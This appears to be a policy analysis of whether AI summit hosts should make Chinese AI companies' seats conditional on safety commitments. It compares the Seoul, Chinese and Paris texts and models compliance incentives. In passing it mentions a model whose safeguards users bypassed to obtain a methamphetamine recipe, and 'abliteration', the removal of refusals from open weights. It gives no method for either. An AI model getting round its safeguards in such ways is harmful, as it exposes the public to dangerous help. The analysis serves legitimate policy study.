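Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 despite its designation on an American trade blacklist, and investors in Hong Kong bought its shares eagerly a year after the blacklisting. If investors could overlook the blacklist, they probably did not attach much weight to a voluntary pledge either.

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies acknowledged that it is a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale and deception of the Chinese companies' use of it. They alleged that the companies had sent millions of requests to models such as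 Claude and GPT since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai (Zhipu) and StepFun, another Chinese start-up. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists all six, while the Associated Press (2026) left out MiniMax and StepFun. Zhipu and MiniMax had signed the Seoul Commitments, Alibaba had been a guest at Bletchley, and the French government had invited DeepSeek to Paris. The agencies did not distinguish these four companies from the other two, and treated all six as part of one national effort, carried on "likely with Chinese government awareness".

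China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was common practice, including among American companies. Whether or not the accusations are true, copying a competitor's model is a different matter from failing to manage severe risks, and nobody should have expected the signatures to excuse it. A signatory might still have hoped for some general goodwill, but the advisory shows no sign of it. A Chinese company that values standing mainly as protection against the American government therefore has little reason to seek a seat at a summit.

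### Fame without a signature

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the obvious reason to doubt that summit prestige is worth much. Neither company signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek became famous and was invited to the Paris summit because of its R1 model. According to the Associated Press, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was making inroads in the United States by September 2026 because some users saw it as a cheaper and more efficient alternative to American models.

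This argument is hard to rebut when it comes to fame. A good model that anyone can download gets more attention than any list on a government website, and Zhipu remained much less famous than DeepSeek even though it signed eight months before R1 appeared.

But a well-known company isn't necessarily trusted, and fame can make trust harder to win. As DeepSeek became famous, Singer was already writing that people had easily bypassed the safeguards on an earlier model, which had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine. A famous company gets more questions about its safeguards, and recognition by a foreign government might help it answer them. Moonshot may be selling well to programmers while losing cautious institutions that would have bought from it if it had been a recognised participant in AI governance. Such lost sales leave no public record, so the two companies' success doesn't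 rule out that a summit seat would have helped them.

Signing is easy, yet DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have not done it, so they must have valued the recognition on offer less than they feared the consequences. They may still have valued it fairly highly if they expected those consequences to be serious. This reasoning applies only to the prestige of signing, because no company has had to choose between signing and losing its place at a summit.

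### The companies with most to gain

How much a Chinese company gains from prestige at a summit probably depends most on its size. Alibaba and Tencent are already well known abroad. Alibaba can also easily share in MiniMax's reputation, since it indirectly held 13.66 per cent of the company in December 2025. A start-up has fewer credentials, so each one matters more to its standing.

Summit prestige should be worth somewhat more to a company listed on a stock market. A listed company has to describe itself regularly to people who don't know it, some of them abroad, and Zhipu has included its signature in such a description. A listed company also has to keep raising money if it loses as much as Zhipu does. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has less need to impress outside investors. A private start-up preparing to list may be the most interested in prestige, because it must persuade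 investors who have no record of its results to go by.

The value of summit prestige to a Chinese company depends more on who its foreign buyers are than on how much it sells abroad. MiniMax earns most of its money abroad, but mainly from people who will never hear of the summit commitments. A company with much smaller foreign revenue could gain more if it were bidding to supply a ministry, a hospital network or a national computing centre. In the American market, though, the companies' Chinese origin seems to outweigh anything they sign.

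Prestige would therefore work best as an inducement for a small company that is about to seek foreign investors, hopes to sell to foreign institutions and has not yet released a famous model. Zhipu nearly fit this description in May 2024, but fits it much less well now that it has raised US$4 billion and has more customers than it can serve. A host would do better to approach a similar company before it succeeds, although the companies whose models most need safety commitments tend to be those that have already succeeded.

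## Access to foreign officials and a say in the agenda

A summit invitation might also give a Chinese company time with foreign officials and some influence over the summit's declaration. A company meets officials at the summit, but it has to influence the declaration in the months beforehand, while working groups meet and governments exchange drafts.

### Meetings with ministers

There is almost no evidence that the four AI summits gave Chinese companies access to foreign officials. Alibaba and Tencent may have talked to ministers there, but nobody has published an account of such a conversation. No contract or contact with a foreign regulator is known to have resulted from a Chinese company attending a summit. Some may have gone unreported, but companies usually announce their deals with governments, and the best-documented meetings between Chinese AI companies and foreign officials happened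 elsewhere.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for technical standards, held its AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. This summit is separate from the AI summit series. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that a large delegation of Chinese officials and executives spent four days there arguing that free Chinese models were the future for most of the world. The heads of the leading American developers stayed away. The Group of Friends of Global Governance, an alliance led by China, held its own session in a room below the main stage, where dozens of Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries how open-source AI could help their economies.

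It is unclear how many of the speakers represented companies. Capelouto named only Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business but now runs a government-backed research institute. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *日内瓦“全球治理之友小组”举办AI向善普惠发展研讨会* (2026) that more than 200 people attended, including American, British and French officials. It named ministers, diplomats and heads of UN agencies but no company, and the Chinese industry minister presented the country's progress in AI. Executives apparently attended as part of a national effort, so they needed Beijing's approval rather than a safety pledge.

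Chinese organisers had other chances to make the same case in Geneva. China Daily (2026) reported that the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run body, held a workshop on open-source AI the next day, where the ITU's director of standardisation gave opening remarks. In *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, Richardson (2026), who attended, described the international use of open-source AI as the summit's "big push".

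Among the Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments, 01.AI has the best-documented access to a foreign government. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, met 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, in October 2025 and thanked him for his work on the country's AI Development Council (Usmanova, 2025, *Kazakhstan, Sinovation Ventures discuss AI and startup ecosystem dev't*). Tokayev also heard about AlemLLM, a Kazakh language model launched jointly with 01.AI. Lee is a "non-staff advisor" to Tokayev, according to Silk Way TV's *Kazakh President meets global IT industry leaders*. The head of the state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, met Lee in February 2026 (Samruk-Kazyna, 2026, *Nurlan Zhakupov met with Kai-Fu Lee, CEO of Sinovation Ventures and 01ai*). 01.AI and Kazakhstan have since set up a joint company, Q.AI, to build models and business software.

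01.AI had signed the Seoul Commitments eight months before the October meeting, but there is no evidence that this helped. Lee was already a famous investor, and he was offering a government something it wanted. The relationship did not stop Kazakhstan from working with the United States, either. On 25 June 2026, its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the country up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Twelve days later, he spoke at the Chinese-led session in Geneva.

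Zhipu has also reached governments by selling to them. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Initiative* (2026) reported that Malaysia's national platform for using AI models runs on Zhipu's open models. OpenAI's newsletter *Chinese Progress at the Front* described Zhipu's offers to governments and state-owned companies in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Kenya. The offers included national language models, ready-built servers made with Huawei, and advice on governance. OpenAI sells similar services and was warning Washington about Chinese progress, so it had reason to make Zhipu look formidable, but the description fits what Zhipu has told its shareholders. A foreign safety pledge would support the governance advice more than the other parts of the offer.

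Zhipu had not yet earned much from this access by the middle of 2025. China Daily (2026) reported that overseas sales made up 11.6 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, including about 17.9 million yuan ($2.5 million) from Southeast Asia. The Malaysian platform opened later, so those figures do not show the platform's value.

Chinese companies can also meet ministers at bilateral events, which summit hosts do not control. Malaysia's digital minister attended a ceremony in Kuala Lumpur where Chinese and Malaysian partners exchanged six agreements on AI and cloud computing, according to Twentytwo13's *Malaysia and China forge AI, cloud tech partnerships*. The governor of Guangxi, a Chinese region bordering Vietnam, also attended.

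### Access through cheap models

Chinese companies have won access in developing countries mainly with their products. Xinhua's *Chinese AI firms support local large language model development in emerging markets* (2026) gives a flattering but useful survey of what they offer. DeepSeek charges African developers about $0.27 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to its model and $1.10 per million returned. The speech-technology company iFLYTEK has built a model for ten languages, including Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and has agreements with partners in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand. Huawei has launched an Arabic model in Cairo. The Chinese government has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years.

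Such offers reach people who will never attend a summit. Munga (2026) argued in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers treat the choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. Once a country's developers depend on a supplier, the country's officials have a reason to talk to that supplier, whether or not the company has signed anything.

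American policy has made the Chinese offers more attractive. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 China pitched free AI to developing countries while the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" should get American models. The same month, according to Capelouto, sudden American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models disrupted the work of foreign companies and governments that used them. A ministry that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers cannot be cut off from it.

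But officials who listen to a Chinese sales pitch do not necessarily buy. Chinese firms built Tanzania's fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's information technology commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was catching up. He is developing a national model that start-ups can combine with American or Chinese technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. The American State Department warned of "dependency on Chinese infrastructure", and the analyst Kyle Chan wrote that China's AI diplomacy lacked substance. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco, however, seem comfortable adapting Chinese models.

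Signing the Seoul Commitments would do little to reassure skeptical officials. Capelouto found officials worried that Chinese developers had not disclosed their training data and that their models' answers gave Beijing's view on sensitive subjects, such as Taiwan's chip industry. The commitments don't require developers to disclose training data or change their models' answers about Taiwan.

The cheap offers may not last. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whether foreigners should be allowed to download the companies' model weights. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China pointed to the cost of training frontier models, which pushes companies towards products they can charge for. If Chinese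 companies stopped releasing their best models openly, they would lose much of what now gets them into ministries, so a seat at a summit would be worth more to them.

For now, Chinese companies would gain most from a seat at meetings where they are absent. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral and several start-ups to the G7 summit in June 2026, where heads of government discussed regulation with technology executives over lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) names no Chinese guest. It also describes a new commission of about 44 members, launched in connection with AI for Good, that includes heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. All the companies it names on the commission are Western. MiniMax or Moonshot can reach an African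 ministry without help, but neither can easily get a meeting with G7 leaders. A Swiss or Emirati host could offer something closer to that access, although how much the companies want it is uncertain.

### How governments draft a declaration

The host of a summit circulates a draft declaration, and other governments comment on it. The fullest public record of this comes from the European Union, whose member states had to agree before the European Commission could endorse a text on their behalf. For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the Commission announced on 19 November that it meant to take part, and member states authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. It showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*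 (2025) records that the final version took account of the member states' comments, and it does not mention any company.

Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full a draft dated 30 January that matches the statement governments adopted almost word for word. The adopted version, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, adds the number of countries and corrects small errors. The wording was therefore practically settled before the talks about hosting DeepSeek's founder became public and before MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list, so those companies came too late to change it.

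The New Delhi text followed a shorter timetable. On 15 January 2026 the European Commission gave notice that it intended to join the discussions, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). Member states received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February and a text to endorse on 13 February. The final declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, differs from the 10 February draft only in spelling and grammar. Fortune (2026) reported that it came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The wording evidently did not change during the delay, so governments were probably still deciding whether to endorse it.

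If the June 2027 Geneva summit follows a similar pattern, the EU's formal process will start between late March and mid-May. A company invited in June will be able to discuss the declaration but not change it.

Companies can comment earlier, through consultations and working groups. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* claims that the French organisers involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Such comments may sometimes have an effect. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Transformer that a planned observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations his organisation had gathered in a consultation before the summit. The match may have been a coincidence, since others wanted the same thing. India chaired each of the New Delhi working groups with foreign co-chairs, according to the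 Carnegie Endowment. No Chinese company is on record as contributing to the French or Indian groups.

### How open models got into the texts

Chinese companies that publish their models presumably want governments to endorse open models and wide access to AI, and the summit texts partly do so. The Paris statement refers to solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" and lists accessibility as its first priority. The New Delhi declaration supports cheaper access to AI resources and mentions open-source applications, though only "where appropriate".

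The host governments had their own reasons for including these points. French organisers wrote in their press kit that inclusiveness meant "access for everyone", and Mistral, France's leading developer, also publishes open-weight models. Before its summit, India had planned an "AI for All" approach based on accessibility and affordability, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision*. Other governments wanted much the same. Organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

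The Chinese government had also been advocating open-source AI for years. Its vice minister called for it at Bletchley, well before either text. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang promised to "actively promote" it, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* judged that China had been consistent on inclusive governance at Bletchley, the United Nations and Paris. Beijing may have strengthened the wording in Paris or New Delhi, but the published drafts do not show which government proposed what.

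New Delhi is the best test of whether the companies needed to attend. No Chinese company is known to have been there, yet the declaration still contained language that suits them. They may have influenced Beijing's position beforehand, since the reported talks about downloads show that the Chinese government discusses this subject with its developers. If they did, a company that wants a summit to endorse open models would do better to lobby in Beijing than to seek a seat in Geneva.

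The Paris statement also did not mention thresholds for severe risk, although governments had agreed in Seoul to work on them before the next summit. Some Chinese companies may have disliked the thresholds, but none had to argue for leaving them out. Transformer traced the neglect of catastrophic risk to the summit's French chief, Anne Bouverot, who had dismissed such dangers as "science fiction".

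### Texts that companies can influence

Governments negotiate declarations, so companies have more say over expert reports, technical standards and their own pledges. Alibaba has contributed to at least one expert report, the consultation draft *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, which it wrote with a Tsinghua University institute. The draft covers global AI governance and China's approach to it, and presents China's experience of governing generative AI as a contribution to international governance. Tsinghua belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, so its scholars could have carried Alibaba's ideas to foreign officials. There is no evidence that a summit text drew on the draft.

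Chinese companies have had the most success with technical standards. Capelouto reported that they helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted. Standards for testing AI models could matter just as much, because they determine what counts as evidence that a model is safe. At AI for Good in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. But the academy is a state research institute, and no Chinese developer has been publicly identified as a partner in the initiative. According to OpenAI's newsletter, Zhipu takes an active part in setting China's national AI standards, which could give it some influence on what Chinese delegates propose abroad. Engineers develop standards in committees over several years and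 don't need a seat at a summit to take part.

A summit host could most easily give Chinese companies a say in the wording of company pledges. It is not known whether any of the Chinese companies approached about the Seoul Commitments changed the text, and none is reported to have helped draft the New Delhi pledge. A host that wanted attendance to bring influence could invite Chinese companies to help draft the next pledge several months before the summit. The companies might use the opportunity to weaken the pledge's thresholds, so the host would have to decide beforehand which parts were negotiable.

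## Choosing the condition to attach to a seat

A host that attaches a condition to its invitations has to decide which seats the condition covers, which text companies must accept, and what proof they must provide. The condition can only have an effect if companies want the seats and some of them don't already meet it.

### Which seats to cover

Making the whole summit conditional would be almost impossible to enforce, because anyone could apply to attend the New Delhi summit and outside organisations run many of the side events. It would also fit badly with the next host's plans. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted the Geneva summit to address how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

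A small closed session is easier to control, and companies probably want it more. They cannot get into a meeting like the G7 lunch of June 2026 by renting a stand. The theme of that lunch, according to SecurityWeek, was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI.

If the closed session deals with severe risks, though, a condition would shut out the developers that other participants most need to question. DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul Commitments, which gives foreign officials more reason to ask its engineers how they test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. A host could avoid this problem by opening the technical safety session to any capable developer and attaching the condition to a session that companies want to attend for commercial reasons. The round table on investment and deployment that India's prime minister held with chief executives would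 have been a good candidate. Some companies might then attend only the technical session, but the host would at least have heard from them.

A place in the group that drafts the next company pledge should probably be unconditional too. If only existing signatories may draft it, other companies can fairly object that they had no part in writing it.

The host would need to stop an excluded company from returning through a state delegation or a sponsorship. At Bletchley, Alibaba and Tencent were on the host's list and also in the Chinese state delegation. A host cannot tell Beijing whom to send, but it can reserve company sessions for people it has invited as company representatives. The Geneva summit is expected to cost nearly six million francs, and the Swiss government has ruled that sponsors must gain no influence from their contributions, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève*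 (2026). That rule ought to cover the guest list, because a company that can regain its seat by sponsoring the summit loses little by breaking a promise.

The condition also has to apply to every company, whatever its nationality. If it applied only to Chinese companies, Beijing could easily complain of unfair treatment, and the companies would have a respectable reason to stay away.

### Three texts to choose from

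Three existing texts are the obvious candidates for the condition: the Seoul Commitments, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. A host could write its own text instead, but companies would need time to study it and governments would argue over the wording.

The Paris Call is the newest, and came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened on 9 November 2026, outside the AI summit series and with many participants on video. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed that day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. Three weeks later, Macron counted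 about 20 countries, Sina Finance (2026) reported.

| | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | December 2024, revised July 2025 | November 2026 |
| Chinese company signatories | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | 17 at first, including Alibaba and DeepSeek; five newcomers signed the revision | None known |
| Testing | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Before release and throughout the model's life | Support for independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
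| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None | None |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No equivalent promise known | A means of shutting down models within the company's control |

Much of the Seoul text is easy to match. The list of good practices before its numbered paragraphs, which signatories also accept, includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased model weights, reporting what a model can and cannot do, and using AI on the world's greatest problems. Singer found that the Chinese text covers much of the same ground, sometimes in identical language. Quotations in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) support this finding. The Chinese signatories promise to assess models before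 release, to keep testing them with red-teaming and "alignment checks", and to fix security flaws promptly.

The Chinese text has fuller requirements than the Seoul text on the security of data and critical infrastructure. It also adds a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters for companies that publish their model weights. But it has nothing corresponding to the Seoul text's three paragraphs on thresholds.

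The Paris Call has no thresholds either, though its signatories name severe risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. The shutdown promise does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA considered the declaration too weak.

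The Paris Call would also be an awkward condition because Google and Meta had not signed it when Stanciuc wrote, although both signed at Seoul. A host that required it would have to turn away two of the largest American developers or make an exception for them, which the Chinese companies would notice. Switzerland is not on either of the early lists, though it may have joined since. All signatories promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For a Chinese company those authorities would presumably be Chinese, so signing might commit it to little beyond obeying Chinese law.

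Requiring companies to sign the Seoul text would exclude fewer of the companies a host wants. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all signed it. Among leading developers, the condition would mainly affect Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Beijing could say that the host had designed it to target them. The host could answer that three smaller Chinese companies have signed.

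The Seoul text would need two changes before a host could use it. Its deadline for publishing a safety framework passed in February 2025, so new signatories need a later one. Its definition of frontier AI also lets a company a few months behind the leaders argue that the promises never applied to it. A host could fix this in the invitation letter by applying the promises to the most capable model each company has released or is about to release.

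### Were Chinese companies asked to sign the Paris Call?

Nobody has reported whether the French government asked a Chinese company to sign. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists seven companies at the meeting, none of them Chinese, and no Chinese officials.

The French government could easily have asked DeepSeek and Moonshot, because on 23 September it chaired a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI that both companies were expected to brief. Zhang (2026) reported this in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, which also listed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as expected speakers. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face attended Macron's meeting, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. The French government may not have invited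 them, or they or Beijing may have declined, and the public record is consistent with each of these explanations.

All seven companies at the meeting signed. Their invitations may have required it, or they may have been invited after already agreeing to the text. Governments evidently did not have to sign, since the American treasury secretary took part and the United States did not sign. Companies did not need a place at the meeting to sign, because Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia signed without being on the Élysée's list. The Canadian government described the declaration as still open to new endorsements, so a Chinese company could presumably join now.

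### Could the Chinese text count as equivalent?

The case for accepting the Chinese text is mostly practical. Alibaba, DeepSeek and at least fifteen other companies would qualify at once, and none would have to put its name on a British list. The promise may also matter in China. Singer noted that working groups of the alliance behind it drew up a pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this promise also became a basis for regulation, a Chinese company might face more pressure to keep it than anyone could apply over the Seoul one.

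But the missing thresholds are a serious gap. Suppose a company tests a model and finds that it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. Under the Chinese text, as its signatories have described it, the company could improve the safeguards somewhat and release the model without clearly breaking its commitment. A Seoul signatory would have to compare the remaining risk with a limit it had already published. Accepting the Chinese text as the condition for a seat would also change nothing, since the Chinese companies have already signed it. American companies would reasonably ask why their own commitments had to be stricter.

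The July 2025 revision narrows the gap a little. Signatories still set no limit, but they now promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

Compliance with Chinese law would not fill the gap either. Providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and a recommended national standard covers 31 categories of risk. Most of these concern issues such as content, discrimination and commercial fairness. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework does mention weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding.

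A Chinese template for the missing part already exists in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework sets two kinds of limits. "Yellow lines" are early warnings, and a model that approaches one needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. "Red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One biological red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents, and the framework pairs it with specific tests of a model's biological knowledge.

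So a host could reasonably accept the Chinese commitments if the company also published thresholds, either borrowed from Shanghai or its own. That would cover the substance of the Seoul text and let the company present its promise as Chinese. The host would have to judge each document on its contents, which is more work than checking a name against a list.

There are a few signs that the companies might agree to thresholds. Jie Tang, Zhipu's founder, appears in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, a list of people who want governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. But Zhipu had already accepted thresholds in Seoul, so Tang's signature is weak evidence of what Alibaba or Tencent would do. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks but has not published the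 evaluations. If so, DeepSeek has done some of the work, and the remaining obstacle is publishing the results or accepting a limit.

Another option is to borrow the condition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a company defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. Signing is voluntary, but a company that places a model with "systemic risk" on the European market has to meet the underlying legal duties whether or not it signs. Such a company could reuse the document it wrote for EU regulators, so the condition would require little extra work but also add little to its existing obligations. The condition would mainly affect companies that have so far avoided the European market.

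### A signature, a framework or an outside test

A signature is the easiest proof to request and to check. It also creates a public promise that journalists and officials can quote later. But a company can sign with little effort and then do nothing. MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the Paris summit, so under a literal reading of the Seoul text they had three days to publish a framework.

A published safety framework takes more effort, since the company has to decide which risks to test for and where to set the limits, and senior managers have to approve the result. An official could check fairly quickly whether the document covers everything it should under the Seoul text. A company could still set its thresholds so high, or word them so loosely, that no model would ever cross them. The Seoul text partly addresses this by stating that it should be possible to assess whether a model has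 breached a threshold, so a host could return a framework whose limits are too vague to test.

Outside testing is the only one of the three that produces evidence about the model itself. Deccan Herald argued in an opinion piece on the 2025 Paris summit that the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test systems before release and share the results. No summit can require that of a company, but a host could make it a condition of a seat. This would demand much more than companies have promised so far. Seoul signatories need only explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company could answer that they take no part and still comply.

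The difficulty is finding a tester whom both sides trust. A Chinese company would hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a foreign government, and Beijing might well forbid it. A Chinese tester would be easier to arrange. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that announced the domestic pledge, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. The institute deserves some credit for publishing such results, but the ministry that oversees it also promotes the industry it tests.

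Open-weight models solve part of this problem, because once Moonshot or DeepSeek has published a model, a host can have it tested without asking anyone. But the host needs the company's help to have a model tested before release, when the result would be most useful.

Requiring companies to publish a framework with thresholds seems the best condition for a first attempt. Companies would have to do more than sign, and the host would not need to decide who may examine whose unreleased models. A later summit could add outside testing, once companies and governments had agreed on a tester.

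### An illustration of what a seat can buy

A simple model helps show how strict the condition can be before a company prefers to break it. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured what a seat is worth.

Suppose a seat is worth v more to a company at each summit than anything it could get elsewhere. Keeping the promise costs c per summit. If the company breaks the promise, it saves c, but with probability p it loses the seat for good from the next summit on. The company values each summit δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1.

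A company that always keeps its promise gains v − c at every summit. Discounted and added up, that comes to:

(v − c) / (1 − δ)

A company that always breaches gains the full v now, but has only a 1 − p chance of still holding its seat at the next summit, and so on. Its total is:

v / (1 − δ + δp)

Keeping the promise pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, the condition is:

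c ≤ v · δp / (1 − δ + δp)

Comparing these two extremes is enough because the company faces the same choice at each summit. If breaching once is worthwhile, so is breaching every time.

Take δ = 0.8.

| Value of the seat, v | Chance that a breach loses the seat, p | Highest cost the company will bear, c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

In the top row, always breaching is worth 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7. If the promise costs 5, keeping it is worth 5 / 0.2, or 25, so the company keeps it. If the promise costs 8, keeping it is worth 10, so the company breaches.

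When p is zero, a company that intends to break its promise can sign and take the seat every time without penalty. Any company that wants the seat should then sign readily, whether or not it means to keep the promise, so the host learns nothing from a signature about whether the company will keep it. The Seoul Commitments, which carry no penalties, came close to this case. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign them, which the model does not predict. But the seat has never depended on signing, so a signature added little to v for these companies, and they may have seen political drawbacks in signing that the model leaves out.

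The chance p that a company loses its seat after a breach depends on detection and enforcement. If outsiders notice half of all breaches and hosts act on one in five of those, p is 0.1. The next host can also ignore its predecessor's decision. If a company would lose its seat with probability 0.5 under a successor that upholds the decision, but only half of successors do, p falls to 0.25 and the highest bearable cost falls from 6.7 to 5.

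Long gaps between summits also weaken the condition. The gap was six months between Bletchley and Seoul, and will be sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. If the longer gap made a company value the next summit half as much as the present one, the 6.7 would fall to 3.3.

The two middle results in the table are nearly equal, so a company will bear about as much for a modest seat with a high chance of losing it as for a valuable seat with a low chance of losing it. Hosts can do little about the seat's value, v, which depends on customers, investors and rival invitations, but they have more control over the chance of losing it, p.

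This is another reason to start with the framework. Producing one takes some staff time and causes a little embarrassment, and anyone can see whether it exists. Refusing to release a finished model could lose a company such as Moonshot a large part of its business, and outsiders may never learn that an internal test had crossed a threshold. So c is very high where p is low, and a seat will not by itself persuade a company to hold back a model. It might persuade the company to produce a framework, which would make reckless behaviour easier to recognise later.

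### The next occasions

The next summit opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027 and lasts two days. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who directed CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims, so a proposal for conditional seats would probably go to her. The first Seoul signatories had nearly nine months to write their frameworks, but little more than six remain before Geneva. If the organisers announced a condition in January and set a deadline in April, companies would have about three months to write their frameworks and the organisers would have about two to read them.

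Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that after the Paris meeting the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) names the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and lists disclosure of risks and independent checks among its subjects. China is a G20 member, so its government attends by right and can block any joint text. Companies have no right to attend, so Britain could create a separate session for them and set the terms of entry. It already maintains the list of Seoul signatories.

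At the summit after Geneva, the Emirati government could make signing the Seoul text a condition for a seat without excluding its own leading developers, because G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the original signatories.

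## Checking whether the commitments have been kept

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all promised to publish a safety framework, but none is known to have done so. A summit host that required one could quickly check whether they had complied. Other promises are harder to check because much of the evidence is held by the company or by regulators in Beijing, or is in documents that few foreign officials can read.

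### From a promise to a score

A host would start with the text a company signed and turn each promise into yes-or-no questions. It could ask "Has the company published a framework?" but not "Does the company manage severe risks responsibly?", because two fair-minded officials could read the same documents and disagree on the second question. For each question, the host should decide beforehand what evidence would count as a yes. Its officials would then search the company's documents, score the answers, send the draft to the company for corrections, and publish the result with the date their search ended.

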